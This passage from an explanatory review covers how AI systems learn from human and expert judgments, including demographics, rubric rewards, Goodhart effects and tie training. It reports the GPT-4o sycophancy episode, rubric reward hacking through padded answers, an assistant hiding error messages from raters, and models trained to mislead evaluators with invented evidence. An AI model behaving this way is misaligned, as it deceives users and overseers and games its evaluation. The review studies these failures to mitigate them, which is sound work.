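Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with short written "value profiles", such as "High tolerance for offensive language". The raters did not write these profiles. A language model inferred them from each rater's earlier answers. A second model then used the profile to predict that person's other answers. The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and tested it on the rest. The figures are the percentages of answers it predicted correctly on the three large datasets that had demographic information:

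| What the model knew about the rater | US opinion survey | Hate speech | Toxic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| All recorded demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Up to 32 earlier answers (16 for toxicity) | 62.3% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

Demographics barely helped with hate speech or toxicity. They helped with the opinion survey, but mainly because they included self-described political ideology, which already partly reflects a person's values. Ideology alone gave 59.2%, compared with 52.5% for race and 52.1% for sex.

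For toxicity, sorting raters into four groups by value profile kept 88% of the useful information in their earlier answers, and the groups cut across all the recorded demographic categories. A developer could therefore recruit a demographically balanced panel and still miss an important division of opinion. However, the profiles have an advantage over demographics because they come from the rater's own answers to the same kind of question. They may partly describe a habit rather than a value, such as choosing "toxic" whenever the rater is unsure.

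*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether what models learn from raters' demographics carries over to new raters. The study used 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness from 2,614 raters in the United States. Adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions for raters the model had seen in training, but adding an ID number for each rater improved them much more. Neither noticeably improved predictions for new raters.

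The gains from demographics came mostly from raters with a unique combination of attributes. In the data on intimacy, for example, only one rater was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less. That description identifies him, so the model can learn his habits without learning anything about Pacific Islanders. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring what an individual will do from facts about a group.

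Other studies also find only weak links between rater traits and judgments. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a set of rater traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in how harmful people judged AI prompts to be, and a model with 24 predictors explained 6.9%. Most of the variation came from differences between prompts. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports generally small associations between demographics and the labels people gave to election posts, though Republicans applied the hate-speech label more often than other political groups. Even if the average effect is small, the effect could be large on the posts that matter most to a particular group.

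In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), however, adding demographics improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, and adding both demographics and survey answers improved them by 22%. The model probably wasn't using these details to identify individual raters, because adding an explicit rater ID made its predictions worse. The benefit may depend on the dataset or the model's design. Demographics still seem too unreliable to stand in for values, but developers need them to check whether a system treats some groups worse than others.

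### Separating what judges see from what they prioritize

Two doctors may agree that one patient is in more pain and that another would benefit more from extra nursing, and still disagree about which should get the place. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, separate a judge's perception of the options from the priority she gives to each quality. They fit the judge's choices with a formula of this form:

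$$P(\text{choose } A)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

In a simple version, $d_k$ is $+1$ if option A has more of quality $k$ and $-1$ if option B does. The weight $w_k$ is how much that quality affects the judge's choice, $b$ is any general leaning toward A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose patient A is in more pain and patient B would benefit more, with $b=0$. A doctor with a weight of 1.5 on pain and 0.5 on benefit would choose A 73% of the time, while a doctor with those weights swapped would do so 27% of the time.

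Cao and colleagues had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and detail. They excluded two models that were heavily swayed by the order of the answers. Among the rest, models that chose different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality. In a small test with seven people and 23 selected cases, the raters agreed on 92.3% of comparisons of individual qualities but only 62.1% of overall choices.

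The models' priorities differed considerably. One gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy. Different priorities only partly explain the disagreement, because when two models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 85.9% figure leaves out comparisons where a model changed its choice when the answers were reordered, which probably removed many of the difficult ones.

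People may agree much less when the quality they are judging is a value. In *Whose Values?* (2025), raters judged which of 19 values each social media post expressed, and the average correlation between two raters was only 0.20. For 8 of the 19, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. This is a problem for feeds that rank posts by the values they express, because identifying those values depends on who is judging the post.

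Cao and colleagues also adjusted the weights to fit a chosen set of reference labels without retraining the language models. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each data source, learning weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four models, but fine-tuning worked better for three of them when it used all the training data. Learning weights also worked better than giving models a written list of the same six criteria in three of four cases, and about equally well in the other. This suggests that the nine experts' criteria may also not have helped because a list can name criteria without specifying how much each one matters.

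Like Goldberg's formulas for psychologists, the method copies an expert's bad priorities along with her good ones, but a developer can inspect and change them. If a hospital finds that missed appointments lower its doctors' ratings of need, it can set the weight on missed appointments to zero. Whoever chooses the reference labels or the weights still decides whose priorities the system follows.

### Choosing the raters

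Experience with a rating task doesn't necessarily make someone an expert on the value being rated. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people with the same written instructions judged whether each of 150 texts was moralizing. The project lead and two doctoral researchers labeled an average of 38% of the texts moralizing, while two student assistants with only a few months' experience labeled 23–24% that way. The experienced members also agreed with one another most. They may have become better at recognizing moralizing, or they may have absorbed the project's definition of it.

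Strict rules can produce agreement too. Kraus and Kroll describe a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that classified violence on television and aimed for high agreement. Its rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama, a grouping few viewers would accept.

Kraus and Kroll argue that if users need to agree with a system's decisions, developers should train and test it on users' judgments. Affected people may also know things that outside experts don't. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites work in which community members labeled gang-related language differently than academics did. The patients' reports in the knee-pain study are a similar case.

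But affected people also have their own interests. A patient competing for a scarce place has a reason to overstate her need, and users in the Twitter audit preferred a feed that was less critical of their own side. Lay raters might also miss a medical danger that any doctor would notice.

Dividing the work may be better than choosing one group. Doctors could judge how ill each patient is and how likely she is to benefit from extra care. Patients could describe how the illness affects their lives. The hospital could ask both groups, and the people who pay for the program, how much each factor should count. These judgments can't be fully separated, since even "likely to benefit" depends on what counts as a benefit. A developer could test this division by asking doctors and patients to judge the same cases, first on each factor and then overall. If the two groups disagree about something a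 medical examination can check, an examination can settle it. If they agree on every factor but still choose different patients, more medical expertise won't resolve the disagreement.

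## What happens when a model is optimized against expert judgments?

Even if doctors and patients agree on what a model should learn, the model can learn to exploit mistakes in how its answers are scored. The theorems on Goodhart's law describe when this should do harm, and experiments on language models have since measured how much harm it does.

### The rise, peak and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model to copy its judgments, optimized a language model against the second model, and checked the results with the original. The second model's score kept rising, but the original model's score rose and then fell.

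They tried two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one that the copy scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so that a larger $d$ means heavier optimization. The judge's score, measured from where it started, follows a simple curve in each case:

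$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha'-\beta'\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the copy's errors reduce that improvement. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, true quality under best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among about 22,000 would lose a quarter of the gain reached at that peak.

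*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that larger language models gained less from optimization but over-optimized by about as much, and that the judge's score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one used for InstructGPT, raised the reward model's score at a given distance but made no measurable difference to the judge's. The number of human comparisons used to train the reward model also matters, so *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a developer should let a model drift for a given number of comparisons.

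These curves show how a copy of a judge fails, but not whether the judge was right, because Gao and colleagues defined true quality as the judge's score. A hospital that trained a model on doctors' ratings would have more trouble than the researchers did finding the point where quality peaks, because doctors can't score thousands of answers throughout training as cheaply as a reward model can.

### When users approved of flattery

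On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

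The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before the release, but OpenAI went ahead because users reacted favorably in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

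A thumbs-up is a human rating, so this failure can't be blamed on a reward model that predicted human ratings inaccurately. Users seem to have liked the answers at the time. Someone who asks about a reckless business plan can say at once whether she enjoyed the reply, but she may not learn for months whether it was good advice. The case supports Chang's distinction between preferences and values, and it suggests that the testers' doubts deserved more weight. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because it rests on the company's own diagnosis. The testers' judgment was also limited because they were instructed to focus on tone and style, with no mention of sycophancy.

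### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Rubrics are meant to make a judgment more specific than a thumbs-up. The developer writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something bad. A verifier, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In the version used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the score is

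$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An answer earns points for meeting good criteria and for avoiding bad ones.

Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever." A short answer explains only when to seek urgent care. A longer answer gives three tips for home care but never mentions urgent care.

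| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Advises giving fluids | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises light clothing | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **11/20 = 0.55** | **14/20 = 0.70** |

Physicians' criteria came into this work largely through HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Some criteria deduct points, for example for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. It was designed to evaluate models, but developers soon began using similar rubrics as training rewards. Language models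 now write many of these training rubrics because physicians' time is expensive.

### When the verifier is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on rubrics for 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the verifiers' decisions.

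Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had just begun to accept and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise under the weak verifier in medicine.

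The share could rise because real improvements run out, even if the verifier makes no more mistakes than before. But the medical model trained with the weak verifier also got worse on HealthBench, where its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about 20%.) The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

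The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

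Scale AI's team also compared the models with medical and science experts on other rubrics and answers. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak verifier 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Since the strong verifier was about as reliable by this measure as the panel that checked it, some of the 15–21% of credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

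Checking every criterion throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that didn't require it. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference usually shrank while the panel's scores were rising. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the weak verifier's own score gave no reason to stop.

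That test also showed that the model could already meet many of the rubrics' criteria. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the medical criteria. After training with the weak verifier, the model never scored above 0.38 without seeing them. Much of the training probably taught the model to guess what a rubric would include, and an easy way to do that is to mention as much as possible.

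### When the rubric is incomplete

Better verification can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. To test for this, Scale AI's team used 500 prompts to compare the original model with the medical model trained under the strong verifier. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties, the panel favored the trained model when using the rubrics and the original when judging without them.

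The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a list of symptoms or a suggestion to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults such as false statements. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the longer answers made more claims and more wrong claims.

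Rubrics end up this way because a doctor can list the five things a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead someone. The researchers call their evidence correlational because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

The "rubric-free" judges also had instructions to score conciseness and relevance, and to rate a long list containing several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard seems reasonable for medical advice, but it also comes close to describing how the trained model had gone wrong. Judges without such instructions might have favored the original model less often.

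### Machine-written criteria and model judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained with rubrics from RubricHub, which language models generated from reference answers. No doctor wrote them. Language models also served as verifiers and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows what happened when a model was optimized against an imitation of expert judgment. Experts might have made fewer of these mistakes, or shared some of them. The team ran each training setup only once, so the exact figures could change with another run.

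Physicians' criteria may conflict less with overall judgments. When the researchers repeated the comparison with HealthBench's rubrics, the rubric favored the trained model while the overall verdict favored the original on 33% of untied prompts, compared with 70% for the RubricHub rubrics. The panel rated the trained model's answers only 0.24 points below the original's overall, compared with 1.02 points in the RubricHub comparison. Physicians had given 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults, which may explain part of the difference.

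But the model had never trained on HealthBench's criteria, so it had no chance to learn their particular weaknesses. The comparison shows that physicians' rubrics were a better measure of this model, not that they would stay accurate if a developer used them as the training reward. Even as a measure, they gave a higher score to a model whose answers the panel thought slightly worse.

### Adding up criteria, or judging the whole answer

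*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the reversal but attributes it to a different cause, the weighted sum. This lets an answer make up for missing the most important point by covering easier ones, as the longer answer did in the fever example.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and then scored it in two ways. "Coverage" is its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, and "appropriateness" is its score on the consensus criteria, which ask whether the answer gets the decision right for this user. Neither set was used in training. They kept the criteria the same and changed how the criteria became a reward:

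| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with "failure clauses" | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score after reading the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

In a grouped rubric, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. For the feverish baby, one group worth 11 points might cover urgent care and avoiding aspirin, and another worth 9 might cover the three home-care tips. The short answer still scores 0.55, but the longer one falls to 0.45 because it fails the urgent-care criterion. A failure clause cancels a group's points if the answer meets a specified condition, such as giving advice that would delay urgent care.

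The researchers also tested the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Under the summed reward, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. A model trained on that reward replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

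These results don't rule out Scale AI's explanation. Grouping the criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness in medicine, and rewriting the groups brought this to 38%. In science, grouping without rewriting helped much less. The missing criteria and the summing probably both did harm. The effect also depended on the task, since the same kind of training improved appropriateness in creative and other writing by 16 points.

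In the last row of the table, a language model judge that read the whole checklist and then gave one score from 1 to 10 did about as well as the rewritten groups. The judge wasn't a human expert, but the result suggests that an overall judgment can preserve something that a sum of separate judgments loses. This fits the earlier suggestion that experts can't write down everything they take into account.

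With grouping, the trained model still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, whose cautious answers covered much less. Points from different groups added up, so training still rewarded long answers, and the average length rose from 3,000 to 9,800 characters. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in 33% of the comparisons it could decide, and another in 80%. The judge that scored appropriateness agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but fell further short on criteria about response complexity (0.45 against 0.57).

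The highest appropriateness score came from a simpler method, fine-tuning the model to imitate answers released by RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage to about 35. Choosing the best of six is very light optimization, which may be why the rubric did little harm. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the answers came from outside the model and may have been better written. The fine-tuned model also lost 5.1 points on a test of graduate-level science questions.

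### Dropping and balancing criteria

A policy can exploit a rubric more easily if the same criteria count at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) therefore removed a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to compare them fairly.

Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change how answers rank on average, but it makes the reward less reliable for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose two answers are each 4 points above the average, one because of a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

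Duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria cover clear organization, a 50% dropout rate removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes all three half the time, and it worked better than dropping them individually in both fields at every model size tested.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities get worse while the total score rises. In their chat experiment, scores on criteria about conciseness fell steadily because most of the rubric's weight was on other criteria. To address this, they grouped the criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. For each prompt, they measured how many standard deviations each answer scored above or below the others on each dimension, then weighted the dimensions equally. Without the standardization, a plain average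 of the dimension scores did worse than ordinary rubric training.

The table compares each remedy with ordinary rubric training. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. The dropout rows use an 8-billion-parameter model and the other rows use a 4-billion-parameter model, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy and test | Untrained model | Ordinary training, best point | Ordinary training, late | With remedy, late |
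|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% dropout, hard HealthBench cases | – | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 50% dropout, research questions | – | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Balanced dimensions, chat | 61.8 | 70.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Balanced dimensions, HealthBench | 34.6 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 55.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On research questions, the ordinary model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the model with 50% dropout fell 16.4. In both rows, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a better result than continuing with dropout. But finding that point requires a trustworthy judge, and the stronger judge in this study cost 20 times as much per word as the one used for training. A developer who couldn't afford regular checks would have more reason to use dropout.

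Balancing the dimensions did better than stopping ordinary training at its peak, but on HealthBench the gain was only about half a point, and dropout worked about as well. Xia and colleagues suggest that the medical rubrics were already fairly balanced. They tested only one model. Someone also still has to choose the dimensions and decide whether they deserve equal weight. In answering a question about a feverish baby, a doctor would probably give the advice on urgent care more weight than the style.

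Balancing also can't restore a quality that isn't in the rubric. Xia and colleagues therefore added a reward model trained on people's general preferences. They removed the part of its score that was predictable from the rubric's dimensions and rewarded the rest. In chat, this raised the late score to 79.6, but the preference model alone reached 77.1, almost 10 points more than the rubric alone. The test gave the preference model some advantage because both compare whole answers, and the researchers had no comparable model for medicine or science. After the GPT-4o update, developers should also ask whether the extra quality people prefer is good for those people.

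Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses one language model to write an answer that earns full marks despite a serious fault. For example, a rubric that requires only the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the fault, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method, and gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings.

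The attacks can reveal only faults that the judging model recognizes. Doctors could attack medical rubrics themselves by writing answers that meet every criterion but that they would never give a patient. This would take them much less time than rating every answer during training. They would still need to review the trained model's answers, because a model can find weaknesses that no one anticipated, and fresh expert reviews helped when Ye and Benton's stand-in judges became unreliable.

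## Cases that raters cannot judge or have not seen

A doctor who reviews a trained model's answers can correct only the faults she can notice, and only in the kinds of cases developers show her. Some faults can't be detected from what she sees, and the model will also be used on cases that nobody rated. Even perfectly accurate judgments of the rated cases may not ensure that the model behaves well in the unrated ones.

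### When part of the work is hidden

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes training on ratings from people who see only part of what an AI system does. In its main example, an assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can suppress error messages during the installation.

Suppose, for example, that a working installation is worth 6 points and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failed installation is worth -4 if the user sees the error and -6 if she doesn't, because then she won't know to fix it. The installation works half the time, and a success always produces a message. If the log is empty, the assistant either skipped the installation or tried it, failed, and hid the error.

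A rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the model avoided a failure or hid one, so both get the same rating. If she would rate a hidden failure −6 and no failure 0, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the log hides a failure, she rates it $0.2 \times (-6) = -1.2$.

| What the assistant does | True value, on average | Average rating if the rater suspects a hidden failure 20% of the time | Average rating if she suspects one 90% of the time |
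|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and logs errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The trusting rater judges everything she sees correctly, and her ratings still train the assistant to hide errors. In general, she rates a course of events $s$ by averaging over everything that could have produced the same observations $o$:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o)\,G(s')$$

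Here $G$ is the true value of a course of events and $B$ is how likely the rater thinks each one is. Ordinary training treats her ratings as if they were $G$, so it produces whatever looks best to her.

More suspicion helps in this example but can cause a different failure. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should skip it, because trying has an average value of −3. The suspicious rater gives skipping −5.4, so the assistant tries anyway and logs the errors. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", in which a system gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. Hiding errors is "deceptive inflation", in which a system earns higher ratings by making people overestimate it more. They prove that if what raters see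 depends only on what happened, a policy that is rated highest but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that isn't rated highest.

A more expert rater with the same log would have the same problem, although her suspicions might be more accurate. The developer could instead estimate what raters believe and correct for it. This correction found the best policy in three of four small simulations, while ordinary training never did. However, Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some information is missing from the ratings. For example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether raters would mind the suppression. Showing raters the full record for a sample of cases would supply some of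 that information, but each of those ratings would cost more.

### Wrong answers that won approval

Raters may also have all the evidence but too little time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged responses to 250 questions for each task, before and after the researchers trained the models on a stand-in for human approval.

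| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model of general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators thought to run. Evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the original model's and still made more mistakes.

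The experiment now looks like weaker evidence than it did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. The reading model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly.

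They then repeated the version with general preferences, but used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or correct the other two versions, so they haven't shown that people would judge the repaired model accurately. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened with models trained on users' feedback. Their result suggests that the incentive matters less when a model can get approval by answering correctly. The result also makes the original experiment a good example of Lang and colleagues' point, since the reward model scored answers without access to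 the text they were about.

The evaluators had a milder form of the same problem, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and few people can read that much carefully in three minutes. Wen and colleagues suggest giving evaluators AI tools that criticize answers or write test cases, but note that researchers had rarely tested such tools on subtle, misleading errors. Neither their experiment nor the repeat shows how much these tools would help a doctor or a senior programmer.

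### Features that merely accompany high ratings

Even if raters judge every answer well, a model may learn the wrong thing from their ratings. If good answers in the training data also tend to be long, the model could learn to favor quality, length or a mixture of the two. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with high ratings in training but isn't part of the target. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models rely on in this way.

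In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that more data of the same kind won't fix this. They analyze direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their proof covers simple models that score answers by adding up weighted features, and it assumes training changes the scores only slightly.

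With just quality and length, their result is short enough to work through. Let $m_c$ be how much better the preferred answer is than the rejected one on average, and $m_s$ how much longer it is, with both features scaled so that the average squared difference is 1. Let $\rho$ measure how closely the two differences go together. The weight that training adds to length is

$$w_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{m_s-\rho\,m_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

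where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. If $m_c$ and $m_s$ are both 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.8, the second fraction is about 0.28. Swapping the roles of the two features gives 0.28 for quality as well, so the model cares about length as much as quality. A million more comparisons would measure $m_c$, $m_s$ and $\rho$ more precisely without changing them.

Balancing the data so that preferred and rejected answers have the same average length doesn't fix this. It sets $m_s$ to 0, but the fraction then becomes −1.11, and the model learns to favor shorter answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the general point, for style and factual content, that removing the average difference doesn't remove the effect of the correlation.

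Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on a spurious feature is "generically" nonzero, which allows for exceptions. In one important exception, raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using quality alone, and the model can measure quality as well as they can. Then $m_s$ equals $\rho\,m_c$ and the weight on length is zero, so unlimited data does solve the problem. The weight persists only if length helps predict the raters' choices even after the model has taken quality into account.

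That condition is easy to meet. Raters may lean slightly toward long answers, or the model's measure of quality may be cruder than theirs. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) adds that the problem can arise even when every preference in the data is correct. For instance, if the better answer always wins and is always longer by the same amount, length alone predicts the winner perfectly. A learned preference for length does harm only when the correlation between length and quality changes after training.

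### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in spurious features. The developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random and trains on the pair like any other comparison.

Random labels on equally good answers are informative because of the shape of the loss. Suppose a model scores the longer of two such answers 1 point higher. Its loss is 0.31 when the longer answer is labeled better and 1.31 when the shorter one is, for an average of 0.81. If it scored the two equally, its loss would always be 0.69. Training therefore pushes the scores together, and since the answers are equally good, it can do so only by reducing the weight on features such as length. In the simple models, if these spurious features vary five times as much among ties as among ordinary pairs, making a quarter of the data ties cuts the spurious weight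 to at most 37.5% of its former size.

To test this on a small language model, the researchers built an artificial task of choosing between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. The building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees didn't matter, but in the training data they were correlated with the features that did. They then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed.

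| Correlation in the test | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.3% correct | 92.4% correct |
| Removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The ties did not reduce accuracy on familiar cases, and they recovered most of the accuracy lost when the correlation reversed. Oddly, the model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, so the tests may also differ in difficulty. In a separate experiment with a simple neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% no matter how many ordinary comparisons the network was trained on. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

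*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) found that developers can get similar benefits from fewer ties by choosing them well. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally, so one easy method is to pick the ties where the model's scores differ most.

In the hotel task, the researchers knew which hotels were equally good because they had written the formula for quality. Real developers would need people or other models to find ties, and Moya and colleagues say doing so at scale is an open problem. Mistakes could be serious when raters see too little. Someone who reads two empty logs might call them a tie even though one came from a failed installation, and training on that pair would make the assistant less sensitive to hidden failures. Raters may also call two job candidates "about as good" when each is better in a different way, a relation known as parity,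 but those differences are part of what training should capture. A safer tie would be two versions of the same candidate's application that differ only in style.

### Telling the model how each judgment was made

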